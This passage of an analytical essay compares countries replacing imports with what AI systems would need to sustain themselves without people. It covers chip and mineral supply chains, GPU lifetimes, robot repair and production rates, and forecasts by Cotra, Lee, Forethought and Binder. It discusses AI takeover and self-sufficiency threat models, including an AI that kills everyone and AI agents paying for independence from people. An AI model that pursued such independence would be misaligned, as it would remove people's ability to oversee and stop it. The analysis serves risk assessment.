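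Half of the rows have no usable price figure. Planned economies set many prices by decree, so the East German ratio of 27 is only an estimate. South Africa kept its fuel statistics secret, and nobody has a reliable total for China's spending. Historians have also written more about great successes and failures than about the many ordinary products that countries gradually learned to make, so the table probably exaggerates how often these efforts end in great success or failure.

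No country has replaced everything it imports. Governments tended to start with what they could make soonest, and the imports that remained were often the hardest to replace, such as precision lenses or high-octane fuel. The speeds in the table therefore probably overstate how quickly a country could replace its remaining imports.

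## What AI systems would have to replace to do without people

A country that replaces one foreign supplier can still buy from others, but AI systems that had to do without people would have nobody left to buy from. Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep multiplying indefinitely if every human died. This population includes the AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them. She proposed this milestone at the start of 2026 because she found "artificial general intelligence" too vague to be worth forecasting.

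### A demanding milestone and some easier ones

Just to survive without people, a population of AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace its power plants, chips and buildings. To multiply, it could at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would have to mine materials, make wafers and chips, and build data centres and power plants.

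To do without people, AI systems would need to be doing the necessary work already, not just be capable of it. If they could run every power plant by operating robots, but companies had left that work to people who then died, the AI systems might not be able to build and install the robots before the power failed. Cotra deliberately made the milestone depend on deployment. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay wide use within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after AI systems could do the work, because AI companies are keen to automate and could take over suppliers that were not. Chipmakers may be slower, since they would have as much reason to be careful with a new kind of repair robot as with a new photoresist.

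*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, also discusses weaker milestones, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks AI could direct people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that it would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems also takes tens of millions.

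Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later added milestones based on how much output an industry would lose without people. Every major industry today would lose all of its output. A combine harvester, for example, harvests nothing without a farmer. AI reaches "adequacy" when the loss first falls below 100%, "parity" when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Adequacy in making AI hardware would not guarantee self-sufficiency, because the AI population would still shrink if the machines made new chips more slowly than the old ones failed.

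### What people supply now

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how few suppliers there are at each stage of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The table uses companies' shares for chips and cloud services, and countries' shares for minerals and chip factories.

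| Layer | What people do there | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mining | Dig and process ore | Chile, 23% | 1,206 |
| Cobalt refining | Purify the metal | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Gallium production | Recover it from alumina works | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | Build, install and service the machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip factories | Adjust and repair machines | Taiwan, 92% | – |
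| High-bandwidth memory | Make and stack memory chips | one firm, 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Join processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Power | Supply fuel, run plants, repair lines | – | – |
| Data centres (cloud services) | Build them and replace failed parts | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Transport | Load, drive and unload | – | – |

The index helps a government that fears losing a supplier, but it is a poor guide to how hard a layer would be to run without people. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does nearly all of it, so automating one company's plants would cover most of the world's output. Copper mining scores only 1,206, but its work is spread over many remote sites. As Lee points out, if AI systems need something from a mine in Chile, somebody or something has to be there to do the work.

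As with photoresist in South Korea, the danger with most of the minerals in chips is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. Akimitsu uses the standard result that when an input's price rises, the percentage increase in the product's cost is the percentage increase in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1%.

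A lack of ore is seldom the obstacle. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. No one mines gallium on its own. Producers recover traces of it while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so AI systems that needed gallium would have to keep alumina works running too. Akimitsu notes that building a mine at a known deposit takes four to five years, and finding and developing a new deposit often takes more than a decade. Robots would add to the demand for minerals, because their motors generally use rare-earth magnets, and the usual alternative has about a tenth of the magnetic strength.

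Akimitsu gives no index for power, because the main constraint on power is the time it takes to connect new plants. Connecting a new generator to the US grid takes about five years, up from under two in 2008. This limits how fast AI can grow while people are using the grid, but it would matter much less if people disappeared. Most of the demand would disappear with them, since data centres used only 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and are projected to use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. The AI systems' problem would be keeping the plants supplied and repaired. Natural gas, the largest source of American electricity, depends on wells and pipelines that people maintain.

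### How long the existing machines would last

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. The grid would lose its operators and its supply of spare parts. GPUs, the processors that run most AI, would wear out after about five to seven years, and the engineers who knew how to make more would be dead. The AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself, but it would be staking its survival on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, because making chips also takes skills that most people lack. The AI could practise first, but people would probably notice it learning to run its own chip factories and power grid.

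A reader objected that AI Impacts had not looked for the partial remedies that an AI in this position would find. The objection is fair, and some of these remedies appear below. But AI Impacts' argument is compatible with Cotra's forecast, since she also thinks AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they could survive without people. The time available for them to learn to do this depends partly on how long existing hardware lasts.

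The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 GPUs at a time from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. About 22% of them failed, 3,093 with memory errors and 1,127 by losing their connection to the rest of the computer. Many failed after about three and a half years, and earlier investigators had linked both kinds of failure to faulty resistors on the circuit boards.

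*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that heat made a large difference to how long GPUs lasted. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke looked at the survival curves for the lowest and coolest level of Titan's cabinets. More than 95% of those GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90% were still working in the best positions and more than 60% in the worst. But Titan's records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, so the operators must have installed over 11,000 replacements during its seven years, some of them probably as a precaution.

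Today's AI chips use more power than Titan's did and have not been running as long. Shilov reported an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. Goedecke traced this to an interview, apparently for a company that pays insiders by the hour, and thinks it was a rough guess. Google has said that eight-year-old AI chips of its own design are still in full use. The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. An investor quoted in Fortune (2026) estimates that AI hardware stops earning enough to cover its costs after about three years. That matters to a company deciding whether to buy newer chips, but chips still work after they become unprofitable.

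The computers around the chips break down much sooner than the chips wear out. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI machine at Google has more than 100 replaceable parts and stops entirely when one of them fails. It cites reports that something fails every 15 to 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with the manufacturer needed for repairs in many cases. The last column below shows how long half the hardware would take to stop working if nobody repaired anything.

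| Evidence | What fails | Reported rate | Half out of action after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's coolest level (Goedecke) | The GPU | under 5% in three years | more than 6 years |
| IBM's AI clusters (*ReviveMoE*) | Any hardware | 2–5% a month | 1.1–2.9 years |
| Clusters of 100,000 GPUs (Wen and colleagues) | Anything | one failure every 15–18 minutes | 3–4 months |

The last two rows assume that each failure permanently disables one machine and that the failure rate stays constant. The last row also assumes eight GPUs per machine, and it is certainly too pessimistic because it includes faults that a restart would fix. IBM's figures, which are a better guide, imply that a tenth of the machines would still be working after roughly four to nine and a half years.

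AI systems could use that time more efficiently than the table suggests. They could improve their software to do more with fewer chips, and move work away from broken machines. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of a supercomputer with A100 and H100 chips, estimates that large clusters need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures, so some replacements would already be in place. If AI systems had robots that could swap parts, they could also strip broken machines for spares. A shrinking AI population might last for several years on existing hardware, but only if power and cooling lasted as long.

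### What machines already do for themselves

In some of Google's data centres, AI diagnoses faulty machines and people repair them. Wen and colleagues describe the system, which has been running for six months in more than 50 AI clusters. When a machine fails, software takes it offline and tests it for several hours. The AI uses the results and a map of how the parts connect to identify the faulty part and prescribe a repair. A technician carries out the repair, often just by unplugging a component and plugging it back in, and the software tests the machine again. If the machine keeps failing, the case goes to expert technicians.

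The system has reduced downtime by 18.3% on machines with GPUs and 16.1% on those with Google's own chips. It resembles Cotra's weaker milestone on a small scale, with AI deciding what to do and people doing the physical work. But it depends on experts, who spend many months labelling faults for each new type of machine. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a similar effort, which uses data from the Chinese company ByteDance to try to predict failures early enough for operators to inspect or replace a GPU before it interrupts any work.

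There is much less evidence for the other layers. Cotra has called for a detailed map of the whole supply chain, showing which tasks are done by people and which by machines, starting with how automated TSMC is. Without one, only a rough picture is possible.

- **Mines.** Some large mines have used driverless trucks since 2008, but people still maintain the trucks and much of the other equipment.
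- **Chip factories.** Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines in modern factories. Lee expects that most of the routine work is already automated and that people are there mainly because machines need fixing.
- **Power.** Control systems balance the grid from second to second, while repair crews still climb the poles.
- **Transport.** Waymo has working driverless taxis, but Lee expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless. A self-driving lorry may still need someone to unload it.
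- **General-purpose robots.** Cotra says manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these are not very useful yet. Lee adds that for most jobs a simpler robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable, as long as a person brings it the parts.

Much of the remaining work is repair and awkward handling, so the share of tasks that machines already do may be a poor guide to how soon they could do the rest. Similarly, the number of Russian systems in the MC-21 airliner was a poor guide to when airlines would receive it.

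### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra's ten-year forecast relies largely on AI speeding up AI research, rather than simply on today's trends in robotics continuing. In Planned Obsolescence she predicts that AI will be able to do AI research unaided, if slowly, within a couple of years. She expects AI to matter more than people in that research about two years later, and people to become a hindrance within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's AI needs. Automating mines, factories and power plants would then mainly require building enough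 robots and deploying the AI in enough places.

Lee and Cotra disagree about how much robots are limited by their hands. Lee doubts that current robots come close to the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. This is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were, though she would want to know why nobody has built a good robotic hand and whether $100 million would be enough to do it. Lee accepts that hands might not have to be perfect, because cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the machines the robots operated, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

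He is more worried about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Repair matters even more without people, because robots would have to fix each other. In a made-up example, a robot breaks down after seven days of work and another robot needs two days to fix it, so repairs take up about two-sevenths of all the robots' working time. If the repair takes eight days, the robots cannot keep themselves running, however many there are. Neither repair time includes making the spare parts.

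Even after someone builds a robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce the 100 million or billion needed. He points to Starship, a company whose small delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years ago and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still haven't spread that far, even though as far as he knows the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Cotra replies that the incentive to automate chipmaking is much stronger, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee is not sure automation would help much with that. If the shortage is of experts with unwritten knowledge rather than workers for routine tasks, robots would save some wages without producing many more chips.

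The incentive is also weaker for the thousands of obscure parts and materials further up the supply chain, as their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out. Nobody is likely to train a special AI for each one. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would learn many of the production tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training. This is plausible, but it makes her forecast depend on the kind of robot that is least developed today.

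Cotra also thinks AI might bypass most of this supply chain. Systems much more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the task to making an artificial bird, which engineers still cannot do even though they can build aeroplanes.

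Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years, including how well robots' hands work, how many humanoid robots manufacturers make, and what the robots cost to buy and repair. But they would disagree about what it meant if specialised machines took over more of the work while humanoid robots remained rare. Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were still doing an essential part of the work.

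## How AI agents would differ from nations

Slow trials, small markets and shortages of skilled people and capital held back the nations that tried to replace foreign suppliers. AI agents might escape some of these limits, but they would lack things that even poor countries had, such as land and the power to tax. They also might not value independence enough to give up other things for it.

### Copying skills

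A country has to train each of its engineers individually. More than 600 American employees spent 12 to 18 months training in Taiwan for TSMC's factory in Arizona, according to *The Silicon Leash*, a blogger's essay on how long AI would need people to make its chips. An AI system would have to learn the same work only once, because its owner could then run copies in every factory. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this copying with the decades it takes to raise and train a person.

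Copies of one AI model could also learn from one another more easily than chipmakers do, since chipmakers learn mainly from their own output. If every factory used these copies and pooled what they learned, the whole industry could move down a single learning curve. But the factories' owners would have to agree to this, and chipmakers guard such knowledge closely.

Some know-how is too local for copying to help much. *The Silicon Leash* gives the example of a machine that runs slightly hotter than its specification, so the morning shift adjusts a setting to compensate. A copied expert would have to learn each new factory's quirks. The essay also cites estimates that in 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips worked, compared with about half of Samsung's, although both companies use ASML's machines. Samsung had moved to a newer transistor design, which probably explains part of the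 gap. Today's AI agents are badly suited to picking up local knowledge because, as Cotra notes, they still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory.

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine working. AI systems that lost their human workers would face the same difficulty unless they already had this knowledge.

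Cotra gives two answers. First, companies would already have trained AI on what the Taiwanese workers know, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable. Second, AI might become so good at learning in general that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first answer changes the scenario by having the workers teach the AI before they disappear. Such teaching is currently slow, even for a job as narrow as diagnosing faults in Google's computers. *The Silicon Leash* doubts that even complete surveillance could capture the reasoning of an engineer who senses something is wrong with a batch of wafers. But an AI would not need that reasoning if it could predict from sensor readings which batches would fail.

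The second answer requires working machines, time and wafers that can be ruined, but no teacher. The closest real test probably comes from Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training. They ran well at first but, unlike plants that also received training, did not later replace their machines with modern ones. Steel is much simpler than chips, but this suggests that Lee's estimate of "decades" may be too long for restarting existing machines and more realistic for building their successors.

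### How much of the work is thinking?

ASML took 18 years to get from a working EUV prototype to commercial chips. Suppose AI agents had to complete a project of the same length. They could speed up some of the work, such as designing parts, writing control software and interpreting test results. Other work, such as polishing mirrors and processing wafers, would take as long as before. If *s* is the share of the time that goes on thinking, and AI thinks *k* times as fast, then:

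years needed = 18 × (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.2 years | 14.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 years | 9.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 years | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

If AI thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 9.9 years if half of the original time was spent thinking, and 3.4 years if nine-tenths was. Thinking a hundred times as fast saves less than another year and a half in either case. Beyond a certain speed, the project's length depends almost entirely on *s*, the share of time spent thinking, which nobody knows. ASML's history is hard to divide into thinking and doing because engineers designed some parts while testing others. Some of the delay was probably neither, since ASML also had to wait for money and for its suppliers.

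The formula also assumes that AI would need as many physical trials as people did. Better reasoning might reduce the number. With a good enough simulation, for example, an AI might have skipped ASML's work on xenon light sources. If half of the 18 years was thinking and AI thought ten times as fast, halving the physical work would cut the total from 9.9 years to 5.4. Faster thinking alone could not cut it below 9 years.

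Agents with enough machines could also run many trials at once, spending money to save time, but not when each trial depended on the result of the last. If each wafer spent three months in the factory, ten trials in sequence would take two and a half years, however quickly an AI read the results.

*The Silicon Leash* estimates that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years. It notes that EUV took ASML 17 years and more than €6 billion, that an advanced chip factory costs $20 to 40 billion and takes three to five years to build, and that qualifying a new chemical supplier takes two to three years. The estimate is one author's judgement, and the essay does not show how it follows from these figures. Some of the delays could overlap, and a footnote says that Taiwan finishes a chip factory in about 19 months. In the 18-year illustration, if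 AI thinks ten times as fast, a ten-year wait would mean that about half of the work was thinking, and a twenty-year wait would mean that AI had saved no time.

### Robots that build robots

Nurkse objected to import substitution because somebody has to save to pay for every machine. Saving might be much easier in an automated economy, as Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories makes little sense when nobody is available to work in them. If factories could also make their own workers, the owners could reinvest much more of the output.

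*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that robots and the machines that make them could at first double in about a year. The estimate assumes today's physical technology and AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

Forethought reaches this figure in two ways. The first divides the value of a factory's equipment by the value the factory adds in a year. A billion-dollar factory that adds a billion dollars of value a year could in principle pay for a second factory in one year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Forethought then assumes AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less.

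The note gives both sums in billions, which must be a mistake for trillions. *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023), from the US National Association of Manufacturers, cites Commerce Department figures that put manufacturing's value added at $2.895 trillion a year at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2023) value all the country's fixed assets, including houses, at about $88.9 trillion, so $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is plausible. The mistake does not affect the result, because both numbers are too small by the same factor.

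The method has larger problems. It assumes all manufacturing could make factories, though much of it makes food, medicines and other consumer goods. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. The improvement from two years to one depends mostly on an assumed gain from AI management, for which Forethought has no direct evidence.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would replace six workers, because it would work day and night and be twice as productive as the average person. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, which would cover a cost of $100,000 in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would need new factories, then shortens it to a year or less because AI would replace the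 people who now do much of the thinking in making robots.

This calculation depends heavily on reliability, which Lee considers a weak point of today's robots. A robot that spent half its time broken would take ten months to pay for itself instead of five, before paying for repairs. Earning the price of a robot is also different from making one. If millions of robots were competing for work, each robot's labour would be worth much less than $240,000 a year, but building another robot would still take the same metal, motors and chips. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first. After listing several practical differences, it concludes that the number of robots would probably take "a few years" to double in the real world, which is longer than its headline figure.

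Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, avoids some of these problems by using American input–output tables for about 400 industries and records of each industry's equipment and how quickly it wears out. He looks for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if they used all their output to expand. This mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy.

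| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, from factory output | Physical capital | about 2 years, or 1 or less with AI management |
| Forethought, from robot earnings | Humanoid robots | 5 months, or about 1 year after adjustments |
| Binder, ideal mix of industries, all output reinvested | The whole economy | 1.2 years |
| Binder, ideal mix, some output consumed | The whole economy | 2.2 years |
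| Binder, starting from today's economy | Electricity output | about 4 years the first time |

Binder's figures in the table are based on factories running day and night, and they include construction delays. The first doubling is slow because the United States makes too few machines for rapid growth and because power plants take a lot of equipment to build. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, converting existing buildings and machines to new uses would save only a few months, because most are already in use or, like houses, would do little to help build factories.

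Forethought and Binder agree fairly well, but both assume that robots can already do every job. Binder also assumes that each industry can grow by buying more of what it buys now, which the cases of import substitution give reasons to doubt. Input–output tables measure inputs in money, so a cheap but essential input hardly affects the result. Hydrogen fluoride and photoresist cost South Korea's chipmakers very little, yet their factories could not run without them. Binder's model also leaves out foreign trade, so it in effect assumes that the United States can make the machines it imports as easily as similar ones it already makes. Countries pursuing import substitution found it hard to make the machines they had been importing.

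Readers raised a version of this objection in comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One argued that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, and another that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly even if older kinds of chip were not. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. But he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger sectors. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder shows such growth is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

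Both sets of estimates also start from a point when useful robots already exist. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, study the earlier stage, when people still run the factories. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

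Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become useful. Drawing partly on wartime programmes such as American synthetic rubber, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. At a steady 10 million a year, it would take ten years to make 100 million, Lee's lower figure. If output doubled every year from that level, it would take less than four. Reducer production should be easier to expand than production of lithography machines, since reducer makers work to within micrometres instead of nanometres and do not need clean rooms.

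Forethought also suggests that much more advanced machines might eventually double in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats can. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* replied that a factory running on solar panels would probably take longer to double because of the energy it needs. The machines Forethought describes would require technology that nobody has invented yet, so their doubling times provide little evidence about how an AI population would first become self-sufficient.

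### No land or taxes, but perhaps no embargo

Even the poorest countries in the earlier cases had land, workers, tax revenue and laws. The Soviet government could take grain from peasants and sell it abroad, Germany could guarantee IG Farben a price and leave motorists to pay it, and Brazil could shut out foreign cars. AI agents can't do these things because they have no territory or citizens, and the property they use belongs to people or companies. They cannot put a tariff on human labour to protect an infant robot industry, so they would have to cover the extra cost of independence with money they earned or were given.

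Unlike a country under embargo, AI agents might still be able to trade with people, which would be a large advantage. POSCO could buy a steelworks and have Japanese companies train its operators, while East Germany had to smuggle in machines and then repair them without help. AI agents working for a prosperous company could order machines from ASML and have its engineers install them. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI would not need to build its own industry from nothing, since it could use people's existing computers, factories and laboratories until it had something better.

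People could also supply the labour while robots were still scarce. Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers. In this estimate, more productive workers double output, better-run companies triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs double it again. These factors are guesses based on today's gaps between average and top performers, some of which may overlap. But even a much smaller gain would give agents more goods to trade for the machines they lacked.

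AI agents could lose the right to trade, however. Japanese steelmakers became reluctant to help POSCO once it competed with them, and the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Governments might similarly restrict sales to AI agents if they thought the agents were trying to become independent of people. Russia could turn to China when Western suppliers left, but AI agents would have no other suppliers if people collectively refused to sell to them. Some countries or companies might still be willing to sell, as sanctioned countries have usually found.

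Continued trade would also give the agents less reason to replace their suppliers. South Korea's chipmakers looked seriously for alternatives to Japanese photoresist only when Japan threatened the supply. AI agents that could always hire a technician would have little reason to develop a robot for the technician's most awkward jobs.

### Who would pay for the last few jobs?

Nations often paid far more to make something than to import it, as the United States did with rubber and East Germany with memory chips. Companies, by contrast, usually automate when a machine is cheaper than a worker. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. If robots ever become that good, ordinary companies will make AI much less dependent on people without intending to.

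For the same reason, companies have reason to stop short of full automation. Lee expects them to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. In a made-up example, a factory employs one last technician for $60,000 a year, and a robot that could do all the technician's odd jobs would cost $300,000 a year to own and repair. A company that cares about profit would keep the technician, and only a buyer that wanted the factory to run without people would pay five times as much for the robot.

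Binder does not think the last few jobs that need people would hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because the people who had been doing the other 19 could switch to the remaining one. This is a good argument about growth, but it also shows that an economy could become 20 times larger and still stop if people disappeared. He expects someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then, but that depends on whether anyone had a reason to.

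AI agents could have reason to pay the premium for independence as insurance if they, or whoever controlled them, expected to lose their human workers and cared about surviving the loss. Suppose full independence cost an extra $50 billion a year and losing all human workers would cost $1 trillion. The premium would be worth paying only if the chance of that loss were above 5% a year. A stockpile of chips and spare parts might cover a short interruption for less money, much as stockpiling natural rubber would have been cheaper than building synthetic rubber factories.

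Partial self-sufficiency would also protect AI agents less than it protects nations. Germany gained a great deal from making half of its own oil, because Romania supplied much of the rest. An AI population that had replaced half of its human workers would be safer from a strike at one company, but if it lost all the others, it would fail at the first essential job that no machine could do. Most of the protection against losing all human workers would therefore come only when the last essential jobs were automated, and those would be the least profitable to automate.

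The last steps would be even more expensive because suppliers' plants are built to serve more customers than AI. *The Silicon Leash* points out that a company making photoresist also depends on customers in cars, consumer electronics and medical devices. If those markets vanished, it might close the product line instead of shrinking it to serve AI alone. The essay estimates that chip factories break even at about 70% of capacity and become unsustainable below 50 to 60%. AI agents that did not need a profit could keep such plants open, but they would have to supply them with machines, materials and energy even though the plants were much larger than the agents needed.

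AI agents belong to rival companies and work for millions of different customers, although the discussion so far has treated them as one buyer. The Soviet Union was close to a single buyer, because its foreign trade monopoly decided what to import and could make the whole country pay for it. Copies of one AI model may resemble each other more than the citizens of a country do, but they can still have different instructions and budgets. If Anyone Builds It, which expects AI to become extremely powerful, acknowledges that today's fleets of AI are not "all working in harmony".

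Separate buyers would have a strong reason to leave the expense to others. If one group of agents paid to automate photoresist production, every other group could benefit from the safer supply. *The Silicon Leash* argues that technology companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft probably would not jointly support a chip supply chain costing more than $300 billion a year, since each would prefer its rivals to pay. China's government has found coordination difficult too, as its scattered work on EUV light sources shows.

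Binder's four-year estimate for electricity also depends on this point, because his model has a single planner who decides what every industry builds. He thinks competition could have much the same effect, since companies and countries that reinvested most of their output would soon outgrow those that did not. This seems right for power plants and robot factories, which make their owners richer. It is less convincing for the technician's odd jobs, because automating them would leave a company slightly poorer than its rivals.

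Governments might pay to automate some of those jobs even where hiring people was cheaper, just as they paid for synthetic fuel and rubber. Binder argues that a country with few people but a fully automated industry could produce more weapons than a much more populous rival. A government that feared a war or a shortage of workers might therefore pay to replace people in mines, power plants and chip factories. This would make it less dependent on its own workforce, and would also make the AI systems running those factories less dependent on people, whether or not they were seeking independence.
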